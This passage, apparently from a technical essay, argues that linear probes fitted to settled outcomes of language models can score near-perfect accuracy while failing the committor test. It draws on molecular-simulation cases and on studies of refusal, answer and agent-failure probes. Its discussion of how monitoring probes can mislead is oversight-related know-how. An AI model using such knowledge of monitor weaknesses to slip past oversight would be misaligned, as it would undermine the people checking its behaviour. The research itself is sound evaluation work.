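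For example, suppose a network has two activations that vary independently. The average of the first differs by 2 between the end states, and its variance within each is 1. The average of the second differs by only 1, but its variance is 0.1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 2/1 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10. The second activation gets five times the weight because it varies much less within the end states. Its weight does not depend on whether it is related to the outcome while the outcome is still undecided.

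This direction is excellent by the usual standard. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Logistic regression, a common way to fit probes, finds the same direction for such classes given unlimited data. When there are fewer examples than activations and a hyperplane can separate the classes, it instead tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. That direction also depends only on examples from the end states.

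Chemists use the same formula to build coordinates for simulations. *Training collective variables for enhanced sampling via neural networks based discriminant analysis* (Bonati, 2021) describes computing the averages and covariances only from short simulations run inside A and inside B. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a review of such methods, warns that coordinates trained only to distinguish the end states can perform poorly in the transition region.

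An energy surface from *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* shows how the discriminant can miss a change in the committor. The energy is

W(x, y) = (5/2)(x² − 1)² + 5y²

with wells at x = −1 and x = 1 and a saddle at the origin. The surface is symmetric in y, so the averages of the two wells differ only in x, and x and y are uncorrelated within each well. The discriminant therefore gives all its weight to x, whatever the diffusion constants are.

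Near the saddle, the level sets of the committor are approximately parallel lines. Their perpendicular direction v satisfies

HDv = −λv

where H contains the second derivatives of the energy at the saddle, D is the matrix of diffusion constants, and λ is a positive number. For this surface, H has −10 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If diffusion is equally fast in all directions, v points along x and the discriminant is right. The notes use a matrix D with rows (4, 1) and (1, 2), for which v is proportional to (1, −0.17). The level sets of the committor are then tilted by about 10 degrees from those of the discriminant.

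This tilt causes little error. By the formula for the committor near the saddle, the committors along the line x = 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.07, well within the 0.15 that Peters suggests as a minimal standard. But Tiwary and Berne found much larger turns, so a small error is not guaranteed.

#### Accurate probes that point in different directions

Several very different directions can predict the same behaviour in a language model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions. For example, the system message, which normally comes from the developer, might ask for one output format and the user for another. They used three kinds of linear probe to predict whose instruction the model would follow from its activations at the last token of the prompt. The discriminant formula reached 97%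 accuracy at its best layer, logistic regression 92%, and the difference between the class averages 81%.

The three directions had little in common, as measured by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine across layers, ignoring sign, was 0.30 between the discriminant and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference in averages, and 0.02 between the discriminant and the difference in averages.

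If activations could vary freely in every direction, at most one of these probes could be a committor coordinate. Among activations that give one probe the same value, another probe would still take every value in its range, so both could be committor coordinates only if the committor were the same everywhere.

Real activations, however, vary far more in some directions than in others, so two nearly perpendicular probes can still give strongly correlated values. The low cosines therefore do not prove that the three probes would rank undecided prompts differently. But they show that probes with very different directions can all be highly accurate, and that the fitting method helps determine the direction.

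### Test sets with a few undecided cases

A test set may include some states from the transition region, and one might expect these to expose a bad probe. If they make up a fraction ε of the test set, then

accuracy = (1 − ε)·(accuracy on end states) + ε·(accuracy on transitional states)

If transitional states make up a fraction ε of the evaluation data, errors on them can lower the probe's accuracy by at most ε. If ε is 1% and the probe separates the end states perfectly, its accuracy is at least 99%, even if it labels every transitional state wrongly.

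In practice the difference is smaller still, because the outcomes of undecided states are partly random. Someone who knew a state's committor q exactly would predict the more likely outcome and be right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If the committors of the transitional states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these predictions are right 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Since transitional states make up a fraction ε of the test set, knowing their committors exactly rather than guessing raises overall accuracy by ε/4, or a quarter of a percentage point when ε is 1%. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the difference.

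The AUROC is only slightly more sensitive to transitional states than accuracy is. It compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. If a fraction ε of each class is transitional, a fraction (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain no transitional state. Transitional states can therefore lower the AUROC by at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is just under 2ε.

Measuring accuracy on the transitional states alone avoids this dilution, but it still tests only whether the probe predicts the more likely outcome. The two-score classifier of Perez-Lebel and colleagues does this perfectly.

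### A worked example with two variables

The following model has a committor that we can calculate exactly. A hidden variable v takes an unbiased random walk in small equal steps and stops when it reaches −1 (refusal) or 1 (compliance). As with the walker on positions 0 to 10, the committor rises in a straight line between the ends:

q = (1 + v)/2

The network's activations contain v and a second variable,

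u = v + cη(1 − v²)

Here η is random noise, drawn afresh at every step, with all values between −1 and 1 equally likely. The constant c sets its strength. The factor 1 − v² is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends, so the noise vanishes in the end states.

One probe reads v and another reads u. In the end states, u equals v, so both probes have 100% accuracy, an AUROC of 1, and the same distance between the classes. Between the end states, only v determines the committor.

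#### The spread on the decision boundary

To find out how bad u is, consider its decision boundary, u = 0. A state lies on it if v = −cη(1 − v²). Since η is between −1 and 1, this is possible only if |v| ≤ c(1 − v²). The largest possible value of |v|, which we call a, therefore satisfies

ca² + a = c

Now suppose that the intermediate states are spread evenly in v. For a given v, the values of u fill an interval of width 2c(1 − v²) evenly, so the density of states at u = 0 is proportional to 1/(1 − v²). States with v far from 0 are overrepresented on the boundary, because their values of u are packed into a shorter interval. Averaging v² with this density from −a to a gives 1 − a/artanh a, where artanh a = ½·ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)). The average of v is 0, and q varies half as much as v, so

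sd(q) = ½·sqrt(1 − a/artanh a)

| c | a | Committors on the boundary | sd(q) | Share of states with q below 0.25 or above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.19 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.38 | 77% |

In every row, the endpoint accuracy is 100% and the average committor on the boundary is 0.5. With c = 0.2, the probe that reads u is a good committor coordinate for most purposes. With c = 3, the spread of committors on the boundary is about that of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. With c = 30, more than three quarters of the states on the boundary are much more likely to reach one end state than the other.

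The exact figures depend on how one collects the states. Walks that start at v = 0 spend more time near the middle than near the ends. If the states come from such walks, the spread at c = 3 is 0.23 instead of 0.28.

A large probe value also does not guarantee that the outcome is settled. With c = 3, u can be as high as 3.08 for a state with v = 1/6, about three times its value for any state that has settled on compliance, even though the committor of the v = 1/6 state is only 0.58.

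#### What a trained probe would do

So far, each probe has read just one variable. A probe with access to both could give all its weight to v, but nothing in the end states favors this, because u and v are equal there.

Suppose the end states also contain a little random variation, independent in u and v and equally strong in both, such as irrelevant differences in the wording of finished replies. The covariance matrix Σ then treats u and v alike, and so does the difference between the averages. The discriminant gives them equal weight:

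r = (u + v)/2 = v + (c/2)η(1 − v²)

This has the same form as u, with c replaced by c/2. Adding v halves the noise, but at c = 3 the committor's spread on the boundary is still about 0.23.

Choosing the probe with the higher accuracy would select the worse committor coordinate. If the end states vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, a probe that uses only v, the perfect committor coordinate, labels 99.4% of them correctly. The equal mixture labels 99.98% correctly because averaging two measurements cancels part of their variation.

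If u and v vary by different amounts in the end states, the discriminant gives more weight to the one that varies less. When the standard deviation of v there is twice that of u, u gets four times the weight of v, and the spread at c = 3 rises to 0.27. When v varies less than u, the probe improves. The probe's quality in the transition region therefore depends on noise in the end states that has no influence on the outcome.

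A second system could swap the roles of u and v, so that u takes the random walk and v equals u plus noise that vanishes at the ends. If u and v vary equally in the end states, the two systems produce the same end-state data. Any method that fits a probe to these data must therefore return the same probe for both. But the right coordinate is v in the first system and u in the second, so the method is wrong in at least one system, and in both if it returns the equal mixture of u and v.

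### Objections

#### One variable may decide the outcome

If a single variable determines the committor and the probe value always rises with that variable, the probe passes the committor test. Each level set then contains only one value of the variable, and so only one committor value. For the walker on positions 0 to 10, the position passes, as does any increasing function of it, such as its cube. If the same held for language models, level sets would not be a concern, and the only remaining problem would be where to place the boundary.

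The objection is correct about such systems, but endpoint accuracy cannot show that a system is one of them. In the two-variable example, u satisfies the condition when c = 0 and badly violates it when c = 30, even though the end states are identical. High accuracy shows that the probe value is higher in B than in A, but not that it rises steadily in between or that no other variable matters there.

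#### High accuracy is some evidence

A probe whose value rises with the committor q must separate the end states, since q is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Similarly, Jungblut and Dellago point out that, for molecules, one can recover an order parameter from a reaction coordinate by dividing the states at the top of the energy barrier. Failure to separate the end states is therefore strong evidence against a probe, and success is evidence in its favour, because the probe could have failed.

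How strongly a probe's success at separating the end states suggests that it is a good committor coordinate depends on how many bad probes also succeed. Suppose one probe in ten is good, and all the good ones separate the end states. If one in five bad probes also separates them, a probe that passes this test has a 36% chance of being good. If 19 in 20 bad probes pass, the chance is 10.5%, barely above the 10% chance before the test.

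A coordinate that separates the end states is sometimes a good one. Bonati reports that a neural-network version of the discriminant, trained only on the reactants and products of a chemical reaction, drove repeated transitions between them in simulation.

#### The network may use the direction that separates best

The direction that detects a concept most accurately is also not necessarily the one that most influences what the network does. Researchers have tested this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing whether its behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from a version of the discriminant to the plain difference in averages, in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model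 and concept.

In conflicts between system and user instructions, the discriminant gave the strongest separation at the layer where Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the model. Adding it raised the share of intelligible replies that followed the system message only from 13% to 16%. An average of four probes, each fitted to one type of conflict, raised that share to 53%.

A direction that steers poorly might still be a good committor coordinate, because a probe value can forecast an outcome without influencing it. These steering experiments show only that strong separation does not identify the directions that most influence behaviour. This removes one possible reason for trusting an accurate probe in the transition region.

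### When almost every probe is accurate

In language models, probes trained at different layers often all score close to the maximum, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them. Where accuracies do differ, comparing them could still be useful for picking a layer, even if accuracy proved nothing about any single probe.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) follows OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model for writing code, through its training. For each of 164 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop or the function `len`, a linear probe had to distinguish prompts in which a word plays its proper role from prompts in which the same word appears elsewhere, for example inside a comment. The test prompts came from different basic patterns than the training prompts, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50%, which is chance level.

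| State of the model | Median accuracy of the probes | Median distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| After 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| After 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| After 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

In each trained version of the model, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes had an accuracy of at least 0.99. Wilam concludes that such figures cannot be used to rank the study's 169 language elements, 24 layers or 61 saved versions of the model. AUROC is no more useful for this, since its median was 1.000 in every trained version. Even on a harder task, telling a `for` loop from the `for` inside a list expression, the median was already 0.999 in the first trained version.

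The neurons most closely associated with an element became much more important to the model's predictions while probe accuracy stayed flat. Wilam switched off these neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens that the grammar determines. Compared with switching off random neurons, the median extra loss was 0.06 nats after 4.19 billion tokens, which corresponds to a fall of about 6% in the probability of the correct token. By the end of training it was 0.40 nats, a fall of about a third.

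These probes detect facts about a piece of code, not the outcome of an unfinished reply, so the study does not measure how well they would track a committor. It does show how little accuracy can help in choosing between probes. If nearly every candidate separates the end states, a good committor coordinate and a bad one will usually both pass.

The distance from the boundary kept changing, so it can show differences that accuracy misses. But distance measured on settled cases is still a property of the end states. In the two-variable example, u and v are equally far from the boundary at both ends for every value of c.

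## Cases from molecular simulation

Chemical physicists have run the committor test on variables that separate two molecular states perfectly, in some cases because the variable defines the states. Some of these variables pass, but several well-known ones fail because the outcome also depends on other degrees of freedom.

### Variables that define the end states

Alanine dipeptide is a common test molecule for new methods. Two angles, φ and ψ, measure the twist around two of its backbone bonds, and its stable shapes lie in different regions of a map of these angles. Bolhuis and colleagues showed that these angles are not enough. In a vacuum, a third twist angle matters, and in water, the arrangement of the surrounding water molecules matters too. Water's role here was too specific for the many theories that treat it only as friction, a source of random collisions that slow the molecule down.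 In *Automatic Method for Identifying Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*, Ma and Dinner (2005) later searched a database of candidate variables for the missing one and found an electrostatic torque that the water exerts around one of the main-chain bonds.

A sodium ion and a chloride ion in water are a simpler case. The distance between them distinguishes the two states, in contact and apart. But Geissler, Dellago and Chandler (1999) found that this distance varied widely among pairs with even odds of separating. If distance were a committor coordinate, it would be about the same in all of those pairs.

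Using distance alone also gives the wrong rate. Transition state theory, the standard way to calculate such rates, assumes that a pair separates once it crosses the energy barrier. With distance as the coordinate, the theory predicts that ions in contact stay together for about 3 picoseconds, but in the simulations they stayed together for about 20. Geissler and colleagues attribute the difference to energy barriers to rearranging the water, not to friction. Two ions can therefore be far enough apart to separate before the water around them has rearranged to allow it.

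Ballard and Dellago (2012), in *Toward the Mechanism of Ionic Dissociation in Water*, confirmed with a committor analysis that the distance between the ions is insufficient, and found that water far from the ions also affects the outcome. It is less clear which properties of the water to add. Mullen, Shea and Peters (2014), in *Transmission coefficients, committors, and solvent coordinates in ion-pair dissociation*, improved the committor distribution by combining the distance with two solvent variables. *Committors without Descriptors* (2026) uses a learned committor and describes the process by the distance and the number of water molecules that touch both ions. It is easy to tell bound ions from separated ones, but what decides whether a pair will separate is still not fully understood after more than 25 years of work (*NaCl Dissociation Explored Through Predictive Power Path Sampling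 Analysis*, 2025).

#### A crystal of the right size

The freezing of Ni3Al, an alloy of nickel and aluminium, is the most direct example of a variable that separates the end states but still fails the test. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* simulates 6,912 atoms at 20% below the melting temperature and tracks the number of atoms in the largest solid cluster. The system counts as liquid when this cluster has at most 15 atoms and as solid when it has at least 500, so cluster size has an endpoint accuracy of 100% by definition.

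The average committor also rises steadily with cluster size and reaches 0.5 at 427 atoms. The study ran 100 simulations from each of 100 configurations with clusters of that size. The committors were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than peaking at 0.5, and the spread was far larger than sampling noise could explain. Clusters of 427 atoms therefore ranged from almost certain to melt to almost certain to grow.

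The study considered 22 variables and found that two properties were needed besides size: crystallinity, which measures how well ordered the cluster is, and chemical order, which measures how regularly nickel and aluminium atoms alternate. Clusters of the same size and crystallinity could grow or shrink depending on their chemical order.

#### A variable that passes

An obvious variable can also be sufficient. *Stochastic Model of Solvent Exchange in the First Coordination Shell* (2022) examines how water molecules around a mercury ion exchange with those further away. It uses the coordination number, a measure of how many water molecules surround the ion, and the committor distributions at two energy barriers supported this choice. Endpoint accuracy would not have distinguished the coordination number from the cluster size in the alloy.

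### Turning a good coordinate by three degrees

In the cases so far, both the variable that failed and what it left out had a physical meaning. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (Church, Blumer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to a linear probe, in which the coordinate is a weighted sum of two variables and only the weights change.

In one simulation, a particle moves in a plane on a modified version of the Faradjian–Elber potential, a model energy surface with two wells whose minima are at x = −3 and x = 3 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). The ridge between them, along x = 0, is 12 kT high almost everywhere, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A narrow pass near y = 0 is only 3 kT high, so most crossings go through it.

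To test x as a coordinate, Church and colleagues used an artificial force to keep the particle close to x = 0 and collected 1,000 configurations. They ran 100 trajectories from each until the particle reached x = 3 or x = −3. The histogram of committors had a single peak at 0.5. They then repeated the procedure with the coordinate turned by 3 degrees:

s = x·cos 3° + y·sin 3° ≈ 0.999x + 0.052y

This time the histogram had one peak near 0 and another near 1. Church and colleagues explain that the wells overlap with the transition state along the rotated coordinate.

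#### How well the turned coordinate separates the wells

The paper does not report the endpoint accuracy of the turned coordinate, but one can calculate it from the energy surface. At equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−V), where V is its energy in units of kT. Summing these probabilities on each side of the line s = 0 gives the following results.

| Coordinate | States with x above 0 or below 0 on the correct side | States beyond x = ±3 on the correct side | Committor histogram at the boundary |
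|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 100% | one peak at 0.5 |
| x turned by 3° | about 95% | about 99% | peaks near 0 and 1 |

The turned coordinate separates the two wells with an AUROC of about 0.99, which makes it an excellent classifier by the usual standards for probes. At its decision boundary, however, nearly every state is already committed to one well or the other.

Such a small angle matters because the wells are only a few ångströms wide in x but extend about 60 Å in each direction along y. At y = 50, the line s = 0 is at x = −2.6, far inside the left well, and at y = −50 it is equally far inside the right well. At equilibrium, only about 3 in 1,000 states on the line are in the pass. Almost all the others are in the wells, where states are far more common.

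The average committor on the line is still 0.5, because turning the energy surface by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged and swaps the wells. Testing only the average would have missed the problem. Symmetry also guarantees the good result for x, because the left and right halves of the surface are mirror images, so every state at x = 0 has a committor of exactly 0.5, whatever its y. The peak at 0.5 therefore doesn't show how well x predicts the committor at other values of x.

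The example shows that two directions can have a cosine of 0.999 and still behave differently at the boundary. The same can happen with linear probes that have similar weights, because activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Even a small weight on a more variable direction can then determine which states lie on the boundary.

Church and colleagues also turned the coordinate by up to 24 degrees and used it for *metadynamics*, which adds artificial energy at coordinate values the system has already visited so that it leaves its current well sooner. Metadynamics sped up the crossings by a factor of about 200 with x, but by almost nothing with the coordinate turned 24 degrees. However, a coordinate turned that far classifies only about 57% of the states in the wells correctly, so this loss of speed is not evidence about accurate coordinates.

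### Classifiers as coordinates

Chemists have also fitted classifiers other than the linear discriminant to simulations of the end states and used them as coordinates to drive transitions. The method is the same as for a probe fitted to finished refusals and finished compliant replies, except that the inputs are molecular distances and angles instead of activations.

*Collective variable discovery in the age of machine learning* (Bhakat, 2021) describes how Sultan and Pande used a support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the closest examples of both classes. Their coordinate was a configuration's distance from that boundary, which corresponds exactly to a linear probe value. They used it to drive shape changes in alanine dipeptide and the folding of chignolin, a very small protein. They also tried logistic regression and neural networks, according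 to *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*.

#### Why chemists wanted them

The approach is attractive because it does not require any examples of transitions. Bonati, Trizio and colleagues (2023), in *A unified framework for machine learning collective variables for enhanced sampling simulations*, explain that finding a good coordinate requires simulations in which the molecule changes state, but these changes are often too rare to observe without a good coordinate to speed them up. A short simulation within each state is easy to run, and its data can be labeled with the starting state because the molecule stays there. Bonati and colleagues therefore call separating the states a surrogate for the real goal of describing the slow motions between them.

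Mendels, Piccini and Parrinello (2018), in *Path collective variables without paths*, hoped that fluctuations within the two states would also contain information about the transition. They pointed to Marcus theory, which successfully uses such fluctuations to predict the rate of electron transfer between molecules. They also argued that the direction of the coordinate can be somewhat wrong. If one holds the coordinate fixed, the other variables can relax, and the molecule drifts towards the lowest-energy configuration with that value. Pushing the molecule along an imperfect coordinate may therefore still take it close to the natural path.

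This argument is about driving a transition, which is less demanding than predicting one. Driving a molecule along a coordinate may take it from A to B reliably even though molecules with the same coordinate value have very different committors. A probe reads a single state as it is, and the rest of the state does not relax in response.

#### Where they worked

Mendels and colleagues first tried the ordinary linear discriminant and called its performance mediocre. Instead of dividing the difference between the averages by the sum of the two covariances, their own version, harmonic linear discriminant analysis, multiplies it by the sum of the inverse covariances:

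w = (Σ_A⁻¹ + Σ_B⁻¹)(μ_A − μ_B)

The harmonic version gives more weight to variables that hardly fluctuate in one of the states. For example, two independent variables might have averages that differ by the same amount between states A and B. The first has variance 1 in A and 0.01 in B, and the second has variance 0.5 in both. The ordinary discriminant gives them almost equal weights, because 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99 and 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The harmonic version gives the first about 25 times the weight of the second, because 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101 and 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4.

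They compared the two versions on silver iodide as it changes from a liquid to a partly ordered solid. The states were clearly separated in the two variables they used, but the discriminants pointed in quite different directions. With the ordinary version, the simulated transitions branched off along different routes, and the system lagged behind the coordinate. With the harmonic version, the transitions stayed close to the path of lowest free energy. The harmonic version also separated the end states better, so the better classifier was the better coordinate in this case, but it took simulations of the transition to show how much the difference mattered.

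The method also worked for a chemical reaction in which butadiene and ethene join to form a ring. The harmonic discriminant, computed from simulations of only 15 picoseconds before the reaction and 1 picosecond after it, gave the largest weights to the two distances that must shrink for the molecules to join. Configurations near the top of the barrier looked like the textbook picture of the transition. Mendels and colleagues report no committor test for either system and say that the reasons for the method's success need further investigation.

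*Effective data-driven collective variables for free energy calculations from metadynamics of paths* (2024) trained a neural-network classifier only on vacuum simulations of two stable shapes of alanine dipeptide. The resulting coordinate drove the molecule across a barrier of about 13 kT, to a degree the paper calls acceptable.

#### A claim about the committor

Sasmal, McCullagh and Hocky (2023), in *Reaction Coordinates for Conformational Transitions using Linear Discriminant Analysis on Positions*, go further and call their discriminant a good reaction coordinate. They studied a 305-microsecond simulation in which HP35, a protein fragment with 35 amino acids, folds and unfolds many times. They sorted the configurations into six groups and fitted a linear discriminant to the atomic positions in only the most folded and most unfolded groups. To their surprise, the discriminant also separated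 the other four groups.

To check the coordinate against the committor, they recorded whether the protein next reached the folded or the unfolded state from each configuration, then calculated the share that folded first at each coordinate value. This share fell continuously from 1 to 0 as the coordinate increased, reaching 0.5 at a coordinate value of 1. The folded state is at about −3 and the unfolded state at about 12, so a boundary halfway between them, at 4.5, would have been in the wrong place.

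This is good evidence that the average committor changes smoothly along the coordinate, as it did for cluster size in the alloy. But each configuration has only one recorded outcome (the N = 1 column of the earlier table), so the result cannot show that configurations with the same coordinate value have the same committor. Testing that would require restarting the simulation many times from configurations with values near 1.

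The coordinate was still useful for sampling. Sasmal and colleagues drove the protein along it and obtained a similar free energy curve in 3% of the original simulation time. They also applied the method to a helix that can coil to the left or right, and sampled transitions between the two coiled states using a discriminant fitted only to those states.

#### What reviewers say

Bonati and colleagues regard a classifier coordinate as an initial hypothesis, which one uses to produce some transitions and then improves with the new data. Developers of classifier methods have done this themselves. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* describes one group that used a neural-network classifier to generate transitions and added the configurations between the wells to the training data as a third state. Another group had no transitions, so it added artificial configurations interpolated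 between the folded and unfolded shapes of a protein.

Bhakat doubts whether the more elaborate classifiers are worth the extra effort. One study used a neural-network discriminant to calculate how strongly small molecules bind to a host molecule. Earlier work had already done this accurately with a simple distance and an added restraint, and Bhakat objects that the study did not show what the new coordinate did better. He also warns that a classifier depends on its input variables, and that choosing them for a complex system often takes considerable trial and error. For example, a classifier cannot give any weight to the water around a pair of ions if the inputs leave it out.

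### What carries over to language models

The physical systems in these cases differ from language models in ways that affect how far the results apply.

Chemists know the forces that act on their molecules. At equilibrium, a single energy surface determines both how a molecule fluctuates within a state and how hard it is to leave. This gives some reason to hope that the end states contain information about the transition, although the alloy and the ions show that they may not. A language model's dynamics are also known, in the sense that one can calculate the probability of every next token. But no known law connects the spread of activations among finished refusals to the odds that an unfinished reply will become a refusal.

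Many molecular systems are also reversible. At equilibrium, a sequence of configurations is as likely to occur forwards as backwards, and a folded protein will eventually unfold. A single long simulation can therefore contain many transitions in both directions. By one count, the HP35 simulation contains 61 folding events. Researchers can also take a configuration from the middle of a transition and run the simulation forwards and backwards in time to find out where that configuration leads and where it could have come from.

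Text generation never returns to an earlier prefix, so no equilibrium distribution determines how common each kind of prefix is. In the example with the turned coordinate, we knew from the equilibrium distribution that nearly all the states on the boundary were in the wells. To make a similar claim about a language model, we would first have to specify which prompts we mean.

A probe may be following the committor correctly even if its value crosses its boundary repeatedly. Mullen and colleagues found that pairs of ions often cross the surface where the committor is exactly 0.5 and then cross back. The committor of a text also moves up and down during a reply.

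The strongest reason for using end-state classifiers in chemistry is that chemists often have no transitions to learn from when they start. Molecular simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond, while a protein may take milliseconds to fold, a trillion times as long. This shortage is less of a problem with language models, because every complete reply goes from a prompt that leaves the outcome open to an outcome, usually within a few thousand tokens. Researchers who study language models therefore lack transitions mainly when one of the outcomes is very rare.

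## How an accurate probe misses what decides a language model's outcome

A language model probe can be accurate because it detects something other than the odds of each outcome. The text may already contain the answer when the probe reads the activations. The probe may detect that a prompt is hard but not how well the current attempt is going. It may also read an activation that lacks information the model will use later. No published study appears to have run the committor test on a language model probe, so the evidence for these failures is indirect.

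### Detecting an answer the model has already reached

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked at where in a text a probe is most accurate and where the outcome changes. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, as it reasoned step by step through mathematics and science questions. For their main experiment, they picked four questions on which the model was undecided, meaning its most common answer came up in only four to six of ten samples.

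They tracked the odds through an answer with a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024). The method goes through a finished response token by token. At each position, it lists the likely alternatives for the next token, generates several continuations from each, and records their final answers. Weighting these answers by the probabilities of the tokens gives the distribution of final answers at that position. This distribution is the committor when there are only two possible answers, and it contains one committor for each answer when there are more. Analyzing a single response can require generating millions of tokens.

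In one question, a book sells at a 10% profit for 27.50, and the model must find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a profit of 3%. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would work out the "loss". At that word, token 114 of the response, the odds shifted from the right answer to a loss of 3%, which the model then gave as its answer.

Zur and colleagues sampled 500 responses that ended in a given answer and 500 that ended in a different one. At each token position and layer, they subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other and used the difference as a linear probe. They kept the position and layer where the probe best separated held-out responses. For the book question, this was around token 200 in layer 12, where the accuracy was about 80%. Token 200 is well after the word that changed the odds and near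 the end of the text, where the answer has probably already appeared.

Even a forecaster who knew q exactly would be most accurate near the end of a run. If every run has q = 0.5 at some token, the best possible accuracy there is 50%. If half of the runs later have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.1, it rises to 90%. Because q has no average drift, the best possible accuracy can't fall as the runs continue. Choosing a token position by accuracy therefore favours positions where most outcomes are already settled.

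Zur and colleagues also steered the model by adding the direction they had found, starting at a chosen token. They generated ten continuations and measured how much more often the model gave the target answer than it did without steering. For the right answer to the book question, steering worked fairly well until token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. So the direction was most accurate as a probe in a part of the text where adding it hardly changed the outcome.

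Across token positions, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the target answer (R = 0.57 for the book question and 0.64 on average over the four questions, on logarithmic scales). Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is undecided. However, the correlation is with the probability of one answer rather than with uncertainty. For the book question, the probability of the right answer fell from a middling value to almost nothing, so uncertainty fell with it. The result is suggestive at most, because there were only four questions, all chosen because the model was undecided.

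#### A probe fitted to the odds

In a separate experiment on ten algebra questions, Zur and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the distribution of final answers instead of to finished outcomes. They measured its error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the one estimated from rollouts. The probe's divergence was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for assigning all probability to the majority answer and 1.53 for giving all answers equal probability. Predicting 72% for an outcome with a true probability of 50% gives the same divergence as the probe's.

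They repeated this with activations from Gemma-2 2B, a different model that had read the same text. The loss was 0.19, the same as predicting 78% when the true probability is 50%. So any capable reader could get much of the information about the odds from the text, but Llama's own activations seem to contain some more.

This result shows that a linear probe can recover information about the odds when trained to do so. It is weaker evidence that such a probe would pass the committor test. The validation data were held-out token positions, not held-out questions, and neighbouring positions usually have almost the same odds. A probe could therefore score well by identifying which part of a response a position belongs to.

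#### Where the odds change

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with far more samples, analysed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models and generated 200 continuations for each likely next token. The curves of the outcome odds were smooth or flat almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forking points. Most of the jumps in curves based on few samples were sampling noise. A test set of randomly chosen positions will therefore contain few that are close to a fork, and errors at those positions will hardly affect a probe's average score.

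Probes trained to detect the moment of commitment also tend to respond just after it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They then trained small probes to detect, from the activations of several consecutive sentences, when the model had reached its final answer. The table gives their results on mathematics problems.

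| Model | Probe responds within two sentences after the jump | Exactly at the jump | Before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 27% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 62% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 4% | 2% |

This is good enough for Scalena and colleagues, who wanted to stop the reasoning once it no longer changes the answer. But it mostly means recognising a commitment rather than forecasting one. The jumps also differ somewhat from jumps in the committor, because an immediate answer shows what the model would say now, while a rollout shows where it ends up after further reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also left out responses in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5, which makes sharp jumps more likely in the remaining data.

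### Telling prompts apart instead of runs

A probe can accurately predict a response's outcome well before the response ends without using any information specific to that response. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many turns, for example by editing and running code.

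In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. A predictor gives every attempt at a task the same failure score regardless of what the agent does, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

| The failure comes from | The success comes from | Number of pairs | Order of the scores |
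|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| Easier task | Easier task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |

A tie counts as half, so the *pooled* AUROC, computed over all attempts, is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. All scores within a task are tied, so the *within-task* AUROC is 0.5.

In general, if a share w of the pairs comes from the same task,

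pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

In the example, w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For one agent that attempted 500 tasks ten times each, w was 0.07%, so over 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks. If a monitor for that agent improved from chance to perfect ranking within every task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

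#### Monitors for agents

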